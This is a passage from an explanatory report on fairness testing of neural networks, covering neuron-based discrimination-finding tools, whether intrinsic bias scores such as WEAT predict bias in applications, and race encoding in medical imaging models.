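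| Gender | 1,995 | 33,365 | 57,386 | 122,370 |
| Race | 13,132 | 57,716 | 88,650 | 172,995 |
| Age | 24,495 | 188,057 | 251,156 | 358,201 |

The figure 57,386 also appears in the paper as ADF's count for gender on another dataset, so one of the two may be a copying error. For gender, 28% of NeuronFair's inputs and 27% of EIDIG's were discriminatory. NeuronFair found more cases mainly because it tried about twice as many inputs.

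A later comparison by other researchers, *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023), was less favourable to NeuronFair. With 15 minutes per tool, NeuronFair found 21,600 cases for sex on the Census data and ADF found 18,200, a much smaller lead than before. Across 21 combinations of dataset and attribute, NeuronFair found more cases than ADF in seven, found fewer in twelve and tied in two. Guiding the search by biased neurons therefore seems to offer no consistent advantage over using the plain gradient.

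Retraining on more cases doesn't make a network proportionally fairer either. Zheng and colleagues retrained networks on 10% of the cases from each tool and then measured how often random inputs were discriminatory. For gender on the Adult dataset, retraining on about 12,000 cases from NeuronFair lowered the rate from 2.88% to 0.19%. Retraining on about 200 cases from Aequitas, a black-box tool, lowered it to 0.45%, which is most of the same improvement.

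Zheng and colleagues also extended the method to face detectors, which have no gender input. They trained a gender classifier on the detector's internal features and adjusted the pixels of a photograph until the classifier's prediction changed. Such adjustments can change the prediction without making a man look like a woman, so a detector that then misses the face may be fragile rather than biased. The reported improvement after retraining is also hard to interpret because it is a 54% drop in NeuronFair's own activation measure, not in the difference between error rates for men and women.

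### Class-level bias in image classifiers

Tian and colleagues' tool, DeepInspect, avoids flipping attributes altogether. It compares the classes an image classifier predicts, such as "man", "woman" and "surfboard". For each class it records how often each neuron's activation exceeds 0.5, which gives a list of probabilities with one entry per neuron. The distance between the lists for two classes measures how differently the network responds to them. If two classes lie at distances d₁ and d₂ from a third class, the bias between them with respect to that third class is

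|d₁ − d₂| / (d₁ + d₂)

If "surfboard" is at distance 2 from "man" and 3 from "woman", the bias is (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2. For each pair of classes, DeepInspect averages this bias over the possible third classes, and it flags pairs whose average is more than one standard deviation above the mean. In one classifier, "baby" was much closer to "woman" than to "man", and the classifier often mistook men holding babies for women.

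Tian and colleagues checked DeepInspect's flags against the corresponding differences in error rates, counting a pair as truly biased if its difference was unusually large. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with men and women as separate classes, DeepInspect flagged 543 pairs. Of these, 218 (40%) were truly biased, compared with 12% of pairs picked at random. The flags caught 57% of all truly biased pairs. Activations clearly carry information about errors here, and the method needs no correct labels because it groups images by the network's own predictions.

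However, a large difference in error rates between classes is often harmless. One of the largest biases on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, arose because the network confuses Siberian huskies with Eskimo dogs but not with rapeseed. DeepInspect also works only for classes that the network has learned to distinguish. Tian and colleagues give the example of black and brown cows, which it cannot compare if they are all labelled "cow". For the same reason, it could not reveal a higher error rate for darker-skinned women unless the labels included skin colour.

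### Measuring protected information in bits

Individual discrimination is a yes-or-no property, so a tool that finds 100,000 cases doesn't show a developer which to look at first. DICE, a tool by Monjezi and colleagues, measures how much a network's output depends on protected attributes. It keeps a person's unprotected features fixed, generates a version of that person for each of the m combinations of protected values, and runs every version through the network. It then groups versions with nearly equal scores into clusters.

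Suppose there are two sexes, two races and four age bands, so m = 16. Someone who doesn't know which version the network received lacks log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. If the score is one that only four versions share, 2 bits remain unknown, so the score has revealed the other 2. With k clusters of sizes n₁ to n_k, the average amount revealed is the Shannon measure

Q₁ = log₂ m − Σ (nᵢ/m) log₂ nᵢ

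The min-entropy measure depends only on the number of clusters:

Q∞ = log₂ k

Monjezi and colleagues compare four imaginary people:

| Person | Cluster sizes | Q₁ (bits) | Q∞ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 16 clusters of 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.875 | 2.32 |

The yes-or-no test separates only A from the rest. The two measures differ on whether C or D is worse off. DICE uses Q∞, which ranks D higher.

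Neither measure accounts for how far apart the scores are or whether the decision changes. Someone whose 16 versions fall into eight clusters between 0.60 and 0.80 gets 3 bits, even if the network approves every version. Someone with eight versions at 0.1 and eight at 0.9 gets 1 bit, although the network would reject half of them. DICE uses the distance between clusters only to break ties.

DICE's search resembles ADF's. Starting from a real record, it generates all the versions, picks two from the largest cluster and changes features whose gradients agree, to try to split that cluster. A local search then generates many similar cases. In the 15-minute comparison, DICE found 79,000 cases of individual discrimination by sex on the Census data, almost four times as many as NeuronFair, though it took slightly longer than the other tools to find its first case.

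The Census network's inputs allowed 90 combinations of two sexes, five races and nine age groups. DICE measures how much of this information the network uses, and it treats scores within 0.025 of each other as equal, which limits the measure to about 5.3 bits. After an hour, the most extreme case it had found was a person whose scores fell into about 36 clusters across the combinations. The reported value for the dataset is 4.05 bits, or 76% of the maximum, and appears to be an average over test cases. This total doesn't show how much came from race or sex. A network could use up to log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits from age alone, and older workers do tend to earn more than people just starting out.

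### Switching neurons off and on

To find the neurons responsible, DICE next compares the activations for different versions of the same person and selects the layer where the differences grow most relative to any earlier layer. This was the second layer in seven of the ten networks tested. The choice of layer depends on the scale of the activations, as NeuronFair's does, but the next step does not.

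For each neuron in the selected layer, DICE fixes the output at a positive value for every input, then fixes it near zero, and measures how the average number of clusters changes. It considers only values that keep accuracy within 5 percentage points of the original. If there are more clusters when the neuron is on, switching it off should reduce bias, and vice versa. Because DICE intervenes on the neuron, it tests whether the network uses what the neuron encodes.

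In the Census network, neuron 15 had the largest harmful effect. Switching it off cut the average number of clusters from 22.68 to 18.22 and accuracy from 88.2% to about 85%. Permanently switching on neuron 19 had almost the same effect, with an average of 18.68 clusters and 85% accuracy.

The neuron does affect how much the scores depend on protected attributes, but the repair reduces that dependence only modestly. Converted to bits, the average falls from about 4.5 to 4.2, and a typical person still has 18 different scores depending on race, sex and age. The repaired network also makes about 27% more errors. Monjezi and colleagues don't report which groups those errors affect, or compare the repair with another change that reduces accuracy as much. Such a comparison matters because holding a neuron constant removes information of every kind, which could bring scores closer together for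 reasons unrelated to fairness.

Results elsewhere varied widely. In a network that predicts students' performance, switching on one neuron cut the average number of clusters from 6.42 to 2.29 and lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. In a network that predicts credit default, the same kind of repair cut the average by only 5%. In three of the ten networks, DICE found no neuron worth switching off.

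Monjezi and colleagues also hoped to learn where a bias came from. They argue that a cause in the input layer means the training data is probably discriminatory, while a cause in a later layer suggests poor training. This inference is doubtful because every layer learns its weights from the data, so a later layer could also reproduce discrimination in the labels.

### Selective dropout

*FairNeuron* (Gao, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) retrains the network instead of fixing single neurons. It is based on the idea that accuracy and fairness can push a neuron's weights in opposite directions during training. For example, using gender to predict income may make the network more accurate but less fair. The method aims to find the neurons where this conflict occurs and make the network rely on a wider range of features.

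For each training example, FairNeuron works backwards from the output and keeps the connections that contribute most, which gives a path through the network. It then counts how many examples follow each path. In Gao and colleagues' illustration, 40 examples follow four paths, with 25, 10, 3 and 2 examples. The cut-off is 30% of the number on the most common path, or 7.5 examples, so the five examples on the two rarest paths count as biased. FairNeuron retrains on the biased examples with dropout and on the others as usual. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't depend on just a few.

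The tracing step does not compare the two influences on a neuron, or even use the protected attribute. Gao and colleagues assume that rare paths are the biased ones, because a network that used biased features for most people would be inaccurate. But a path may be rare because the person has an unusual job, and a bias against half the population could easily follow a common path.

The results are still good on some datasets. On Census, the parity gap for gender fell from 0.079 to 0.020 and the equal-opportunity gap from 0.102 to 0.031, while accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 83.2%. On German Credit, a dataset of 600 loan applicants, the parity gap barely changed, from 0.048 to 0.047. Gao and colleagues think the dataset had too few records for the path analysis to work.

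On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the parity gap for race fell from 0.341 to 0.013 and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 79.9%. Such a large gain in accuracy suggests that the original network was badly trained. It is also unclear what this baseline was, because the paper gives identical figures elsewhere for a network trained entirely with dropout. As a control, Gao and colleagues applied dropout to the same number of randomly chosen examples. Accuracy reached 74.9%, but the parity gap was 0.325. Choosing examples by their paths therefore helped reduce the gap, whether or not the bias arises in those paths.

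### Unrealistic people and later work

All these tools except DeepInspect were tested on the same few old tabular datasets, which some of the networks had probably memorised. The networks that Zhang's, Zheng's and Monjezi's teams tested on German Credit had 100% accuracy, while the one Gao's team tested reached 73.4%. Discrimination found in a network that has memorised 600 people's records may be a poor guide to discrimination in a network that a bank would use.

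A more basic problem is that the generated people can be unrealistic. Zheng and colleagues mention that a search on Adult can produce someone aged 150, so they limit each feature to its permitted range. That doesn't rule out impossible combinations. Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that changing protected values can create unrealistic people, such as a married person who is too young to marry, and suggest adding rules to exclude them. A network has no training examples of such people, so its decisions about them may be erratic without affecting anyone real. *Latent Imitator* (2023) searches for natural-looking cases instead, using only the network's outputs. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also criticizes ADF, NeuronFair and DICE for generating unrealistic cases.

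Much recent work has moved away from neurons. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) says that ADF and EIDIG suffer from vanishing gradients and get stuck in local optima, and presents PyFair, which uses a solver to explore inputs more systematically. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims for repairs with a mathematical guarantee of individual fairness, which retraining on discovered cases can't provide. The older methods remain reference points for practical tools such as *FairLint-DL* (2026), which brings fairness debugging into a programmer's editor. The idea of disabling selected neurons has since spread to language models, but nobody seems to have independently tested DICE's neuron rankings on larger networks yet.

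*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) traces unfair decisions to training labels instead of neurons. Its method searches for a small set of label changes that would have altered the network's prediction for a particular person. This approach addresses biased labels directly, whereas the neuron-based tools could at best show where those labels affect the network.

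## Do biased internal associations predict biased outputs?

The networks in those software tests each made one kind of decision, but a language model can be used to build many applications, from CV screening to hate speech filters. Testing every one of them for bias takes a lot of work. It would be much easier to score the language model once and use the score to predict how biased its applications will be. Researchers call a score computed inside the model intrinsic and one computed from an application's results extrinsic.

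To test whether internal bias predicts output bias, researchers collect several versions of a model, score each version on both and correlate the scores. The correlation coefficient r is 1 if the plotted scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. Spearman's correlation is similar but uses only the rank order of the scores.

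### The Word Embedding Association Test

The dispute began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers called a vector. Algorithms such as word2vec and fastText learn these vectors from large collections of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

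Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017, modelling it on a test that psychologists use to measure implicit bias in people. WEAT takes two lists of target words, X and Y, such as typically male and typically female jobs, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female pronouns. Each target word w gets a score

s(w) = (average of cos(w, a) over A) − (average of cos(w, b) over B)

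and the effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

Suppose an embedding gives these invented similarities:

| Word | List | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| programmer | X | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| nurse | Y | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| librarian | Y | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

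The two averages are 0.15 and −0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.158, so d = 0.30 / 0.158 = 1.90, out of a maximum of 2. If every s were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.90. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how strongly gendered the words are.

A large d can also arise by chance. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) describes the usual safeguard, a permutation test. It regroups the target words at random and counts how often d is at least as large as the observed value. Here, four words can be split into the two lists in six ways, and only the observed split gives a d this large, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. Real tests use longer lists. Even so, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT, citing a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that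 it systematically overestimates bias.

### No reliable correlation

Many researchers tried to lower WEAT scores because they believed this would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, 2020) found no earlier study that had checked this belief, although they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences.

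The researchers trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and varied how stereotyped they were, either by removing stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart after training. They then built applications on the altered embeddings, training hundreds of models in all.

One application was coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from the WinoBias dataset, which includes "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A fair system should link the pronoun to the physician just as reliably when it is "she". The other application was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where bias was the difference between groups in precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) or recall (the share of hateful tweets that are flagged).

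Only coreference with word2vec showed a clear positive correlation, which was moderate and disappeared with fastText. English hate speech showed no overall relationship, partly because two opposite trends cancelled out. Recall bias rose with WEAT when the vectors were moved, but fell when the training text was changed. Spanish showed no overall positive correlation for bias against either women or migrants.

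In Spanish, an internal score can also easily measure grammatical gender instead of bias. Words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, and the existing Spanish word lists contained mostly feminine nouns for both science (*ciencia*) and art (*escultura*), so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to write new lists that balanced grammatical gender.

Output bias also varied with the type of word embedding. Before any alteration, the English hate speech detector's precision with fastText was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for those targeting women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to test applications directly and to put more effort into creating test data for that purpose.

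### Measuring the same bias on both sides

The WEAT lists in that experiment concerned careers and family, maths and the arts, and science and the arts, whereas WinoBias concerns specific jobs. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues considered this as close a match as possible. Katô and Miyao (2024) disagreed in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, arguing that an embedding could link maths with men without linking physicians with men. They repeated the experiment with 45 versions of the embeddings, taking the words for WEAT from the application's own dataset. For coreference, these were the WinoBias jobs and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her".

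The table gives the range of Spearman correlations with WEAT across both embedding algorithms and several measures of application bias.

| Application bias | Standard WEAT lists | Words from the application's data |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The coreference result shows that WEAT can predict application bias. But in the new experiment, Katô and Miyao changed the words in the test and also used each set of words, with similar ones added, to alter the embeddings. The matched experiment therefore moved "physician" towards "he" or "she", which changes the WEAT score and also affects which person a coreference system picks. The high correlation is good evidence that changing these associations changes both scores, but weaker evidence that WEAT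 could rank embeddings not altered in this way.

Matching the words made little difference for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that a tweet containing a hateful word isn't necessarily hate speech, so a detector's decision depends on more than the associations of single words. Coreference resolution is closer to what WEAT measures because the system has to connect a pronoun with a job. Katô and Miyao could not confirm this explanation.

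Even for coreference, a WEAT score of zero did not mean an unbiased application. The gap in F1, which combines precision and recall, was still about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the relationship is roughly a line,

application bias = a + b × internal score

then r indicates how closely the points follow the line but says nothing about a, the bias that remains when the internal score is zero.

### Newer models and noisy measurements

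In later language models, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared internal and application bias scores for 19 such models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The scores measured differences between genders, races and religions. Few of the correlations between internal and application scores were significantly positive.

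Matching the kind of bias again made a difference. CEAT, the version of WEAT for these models, normally uses pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues replaced them with toxic and non-toxic words, CEAT's correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The other eight correlations with toxicity measures were much lower, ranging from 0.04 to 0.56.

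Such correlations are hard to interpret when they come from only a few models. Cao and colleagues excluded seven models that were unsuitable for generating text, leaving 12. With that many, r must exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some internal scores tracked bias in an occupation classifier and others hardly did, but it compared only five models, which raises the threshold to 0.88.

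Measurement noise lowers correlations further. Under the usual statistical assumptions,

observed r = true r × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning how well each correlates with a repeat of itself. If both are 0.6, a perfect relationship appears as a correlation of 0.6. Output scores can be very sensitive to settings. In one of Cao and colleagues' checks, raising the sampling temperature, which makes generated text more varied, increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%.

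Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as internal. Two of Cao and colleagues' three intrinsic scores use the probabilities a model assigns to words or sentences, which are outputs as this report defines them. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) explains that, for word embeddings, "intrinsic" referred only to the vectors, but researchers have since stretched the term to include some kinds of task performance.

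### A probe instead of word lists

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, replaced word lists with a probe that reads gender from a model's activations. Its accuracy can be misleading, so they measured compression instead:

compression = (bits needed to record the gender labels without the activations) / (bits needed with the probe's predictions)

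Recording 1,000 binary labels takes 1,000 bits. If the probe's predictions reduce this to 250 bits, the labels are compressed by a factor of 4. The probe learns from a growing share of the examples and predicts the rest, so compression is higher when gender is easy to learn from the activations.

In one study, researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on two tasks, using either ordinary data or data altered to reduce bias. For coreference, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the F1 gap (r² = 0.821), compared with 25% for CEAT. Models whose training data included copies of sentences with male and female terms swapped had compression of about 1.5 and F1 gaps of 2.3 to 2.4 points. The others had compression of about 2 and gaps of 6.6 to 7.3 points. The correlation with compression is strong, but it comes from only four kinds of training data, and most of it is due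 to the difference between these two groups of models.

The second task was to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Here Orgad and colleagues measured bias as the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women in an occupation and how much better the model identified that occupation for women than for men. They then froze the language model and retrained only the final classification layer on the original data.

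| Training data for the language model | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Genders balanced by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Genders balanced by removing examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Compression barely predicted this bias before retraining (r² = 0.046) and predicted it somewhat better afterwards (r² = 0.304). Much of the change came from the third model. Its outputs looked far less biased than the others', but gender was still nearly as easy to read from its activations as in the original model, and the bias returned with a new final layer. An output test alone would have missed this risk. Compression was still an imprecise guide, since the last two models ended with nearly the same bias even though one had twice the other's compression.

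Orgad and colleagues also trained a classifier on balanced data without changing the language model, and the classifier's bias was only 0.15. A score computed inside the language model would be the same for this classifier and a more biased one built on the same activations.

The two tasks may differ because the probes measured different things. In coreference, the probe predicted a job's stereotypical gender from the activation for the job's name, and this association causes the errors. In the biographies, the probe predicted the actual gender of the person described. A model can encode from the word "she" that someone is a woman without using this to guess her job.

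### When the two measurements use different data

In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) kept the occupation models but measured compression on WinoBias sentences instead of biographies. Compression had accounted for 57% of the variation in one output measure when measured on biographies (r² = 0.567), but it accounted for only 2.5% when measured on WinoBias (r² = 0.025).

The starting r² of 0.567 is unusually favourable. It matches the strongest of the nine relationships Orgad and colleagues found for this task after retraining, and that relationship had an r² of only 0.202 before retraining. The drop to 0.025 still matters, because it means a model doesn't have a single level of gender bias that any suitable dataset can measure. Studies often measure internal bias on simple template sentences unrelated to the application, and the resulting score may predict nothing about bias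 in the application.

Output measures have the same weakness. When Orgad and Belinkov tested an occupation classifier on the original biographies, its precision advantage for women was larger in occupations with more women, with a correlation of 0.71. When they removed examples so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the correlation was −0.89. The classifier was the same in both tests, so an internal score that correctly predicted the direction of one correlation would have been wrong about the other.

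### Chat models and the same neutral prompts

*Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, March 2026) avoids the mismatch by using the same prompts for both measurements. The researchers tested three small open chat models, one each from the Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote prompts such as "My friend is a nurse" for 14 professions and 16 sports, and similar ones for months, languages, diseases and colours, which they didn't expect to be gendered. They phrased each item six ways and had each model continue each phrasing ten times.

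Another model labelled the 60 continuations as female (F), male (M) or neutral (N), which gives the expressed bias:

expressed bias = (F − M) / (F + M + N)

A profession with 3 female and 57 male continuations scores −0.90. To score the encoded bias, Bouchouchi and colleagues took the activation at the end of each prompt, measured how far it lay along a gender direction, and averaged the results over the six phrasings. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two scores across the items in each category.

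The correlation was high for professions and sports from the earliest layers on, but close to zero for the other categories. The paper plots the correlations by layer and doesn't give exact values. With 14 professions, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.54 to be significant in a single test.

Each data point in this study is a profession rather than a model, so the correlation measures something different from the earlier ones. Suppose two models encode nurse as most female, teacher as slightly female and butcher as most male. The first model's outputs have gender scores of 0.90, 0.30 and −0.90 for these professions, and the second's have scores of 0.05, 0.02 and −0.04. Spearman's correlation is 1 for both, although the first model is far more biased. The result suggests that encoded gender can predict which professions a model will stereotype, but it doesn't show that encoded gender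 can rank models by how biased they are.

Bouchouchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias. In Llama, the expressed bias for electricians shrank from −0.90 to −0.17. To summarise a whole category, they used a polarisation score,

polarisation = average of |bias − m| / (1 + |m|)

where m is the category's average bias. For professions it was 0.44 before fine-tuning and fell close to the level of the neutral categories. The spread of encoded scores also fell, but it stayed above the range they obtained from 200 random directions. The encoded scores after fine-tuning still correlated about as well with the bias the model had expressed before.

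The ranking's persistence is evidence that fine-tuning left much of the structure in place. It doesn't measure how much weaker the associations became, since halving every score would leave the ranks unchanged. Bouchouchi and colleagues also report that prompting the model to describe people according to the gender roles of the 1950s restored the polarisation to 0.39, but a model with no bias of its own could give the same answers if it had learned about those roles.

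Ordinary writing tasks gave a better warning of remaining bias. Fine-tuning lowered polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 when Llama wrote exercises for people learning English, but did not lower it in bedtime stories. An auditor who checked only sentence completions or exercises would have missed the polarisation in the stories, but the associations still encoded in the model were a reason to keep testing.

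Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken the relationship between internal associations and outputs. *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) compared embeddings with outputs for seven kinds of stereotype about women. In the instruction-tuned LLaMA-2-7b-Chat, the correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.0008), which leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. The correlation was 0.39 (p = 0.054) in BERT, and the pattern was inconsistent in the base LLaMA-2 model.

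### Encoded as female, output as male

Another study found a mismatch in models that answer questions about images. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (May 2026) used an image generator to create 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, all showing workers whose gender was not visible. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. When asked to describe the images, all the models except LLaVA almost always avoided mentioning gender. The researchers then asked the models to guess, in one word, whether the person was male or female.

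For the internal score, they compared the activation for each small patch of an image with a list of gendered words and took the 20 nearest:

patch score = (female words − male words) / 20

Fourteen female words and six male words give a score of 0.4. An image's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

The table shows the share of forced guesses that were "female" for seven of the occupations. The internal leaning is from the middle layers.

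| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Internal leaning | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | Male | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Florist | 66% | Female | 15% | 17% | 12% | 18% |
| Cleaner | 86% | Male | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Nurse | 87% | Female | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | Female | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | Female | 60% | 53% | 27% | 47% |
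| Makeup artist | 98% | Female | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% |

The models encoded some occupations as female but mostly called them male in their outputs, including florist, hairdresser and preschool teacher. No occupation showed the reverse. The female signal for these occupations peaked in the middle layers and collapsed towards the final layers, while male signals persisted. The layer an auditor chooses therefore affects whether internal associations and outputs seem to disagree.

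The disagreement also depends on the cutoff between categories. Averaged over the four models, 57% of guesses for nurses and 47% for preschool teachers were female, which puts the two occupations in different categories. The guesses still varied with the occupation. In the seven occupations where women hold more than 70% of US jobs, the models guessed female 23% to 42% of the time. In the five where women hold less than 30%, they did so 2% to 8% of the time. A general male default combined with occupational stereotypes would produce this pattern. In terms of the line above, the constant a is strongly male, while b can still be positive.

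This makes the study easier to reconcile with Bouchouchi and colleagues' results. Their polarisation score subtracts the category's average, so a model that called every worker male would score zero. Rank correlations are also unaffected by a uniform default. The vision-language study detected the default because it measured which answer was more common.

The default may not come entirely from the models. One person checked the generated images for visible signs of gender, but subtler signs, such as body shape, may have remained. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared internal scores on real photographs for only two occupations, construction workers and nurses, with ten images each. The layer-by-layer pattern matched well for construction workers (r = 0.90), but the match for nurses was not significant (r = 0.64, p = 0.12). Neither occupation was among those that the models encoded as female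 but mostly called male.

The internal score also may not describe the person in the picture. An image of a florist may have a female score because of the flowers. Changing only the colour of a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female signal. A model could associate the scene with women without using that association to infer the worker's gender.

### Using an internal score as a warning

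A correlation between encoded and expressed bias doesn't show that the model uses the encoded bias when it produces outputs. Bouchouchi and colleagues tested this separately by removing the gender direction from Llama's activations, which reduced the model's polarisation for professions from 0.44 to 0.08.

Internal bias scores can be a useful warning even if they don't measure the cause of biased outputs, as long as they predict those outputs well enough. If the scores correlate with application bias at r, the typical error when predicting from them is √(1 − r²) times the error from guessing the average every time. At r = 0.9, the error falls to 44%, which helps in deciding which models to test first. At r = 0.55, it is still 84%. The best results so far came from scores that measured the same association as the application, such as the one between pronouns and jobs for coreference. A developer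 would need to confirm the correlation on several similar models whose outputs had already been tested, and check it again after changing the task or the final layer.

A high score is therefore a reason to test outputs more thoroughly, but outputs should be tested even when the score is low. One reason is the bias that remained at a WEAT score of zero. Another comes from *Aligned but Blind* (2025), which reports that alignment training can increase implicit racial bias by making models less aware of race. Its explanation is that suppressing a sensitive concept also makes a model worse at detecting bias. In such a model, a weaker internal signal for race would not be evidence of less bias.

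Internal scores matter most when another system will use the activations directly, as some image search and ranking tools do. In a preliminary test, Marin-Llobet and colleagues took pictures of workers whose gender was ambiguous and found the clearly gendered pictures with the closest activations. For florists and preschool teachers, 70% to 80% of these matches showed women, although the models' guesses for both occupations were mostly male. But the reference collection was small, and its women were in indoor service settings while its men were doing physical work outdoors, so the search may have matched scenes rather than gender.

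## Medical image models that encode race, sex and age

Neural networks can identify a patient's race from several kinds of medical scan, although radiologists generally believe that scans don't reveal it. Software that reads scans might therefore be able to discriminate by race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on scans labelled with the race that patients had reported. For chest X-rays, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99, meaning that the network gave a Black patient a higher score than a patient of another race in 94% to 99% of random pairs. The AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. For chest CT scans it was 0.96, or 0.87 to 0.90 on scans from elsewhere, and for mammograms it was 0.81.

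Gichoya and colleagues then looked for features that could explain these results. They tried to predict race from the most likely features alone, and they removed other possible features from the images.

| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64 to 0.65 |
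| Chest X-rays with no disease | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |

Networks could also predict race from severely degraded images. They did better than chance on images of only 4 × 4 pixels, and usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. They could also predict race from filtered images that radiologists no longer recognised as X-rays. Of the disease controls, only training on data with an equal distribution of diseases lowered the AUROC substantially, to 0.75, although part of that drop could come from having less data if the balancing discarded images.

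Race is harder to predict from some heart scans. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at several institutions, but predicted race less well, and mostly through other characteristics that differed between racial groups. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found a strong race signal, but it came mainly from fat under the skin and image artefacts rather than the heart.

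### Why a probe can't show that a classifier uses race

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that medical networks appear to use race to produce different outcomes, but their experiments don't establish this. The researchers trained networks specifically to predict race and took no new measurements of gaps in diagnosis. Their conclusion combines their result with earlier findings that disease classifiers make more errors for some groups.

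A more direct test is to train a probe for race on the last hidden layer of a disease classifier. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* why this kind of probe is not enough either. They applied it to four networks, using X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert dataset.

| What the network learned from | AUROC, White | AUROC, Asian | AUROC, Black |
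|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race about as well from the network trained on everyday photographs, with no X-rays, as from the disease classifiers. This shows that general-purpose image features preserve information about race, but not that training on disease taught the classifiers to recognise race or that their disease predictions depend on race.

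A network can encode race without using it, even if every neuron affects the prediction. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, and the disease score is a + b. If a − b differs by race but varies independently of a + b, a probe can recover race from the two neurons even though the disease score contains no information about race. A useful test must therefore measure how race relates to the direction that determines the prediction.

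Glocker and colleagues did this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the disease classifier, the first direction separated healthy from ill patients, and plots showed no obvious separation by race or sex, though younger patients clustered with the healthy ones. They also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. In that network, the first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. Accuracy on disease hardly changed.

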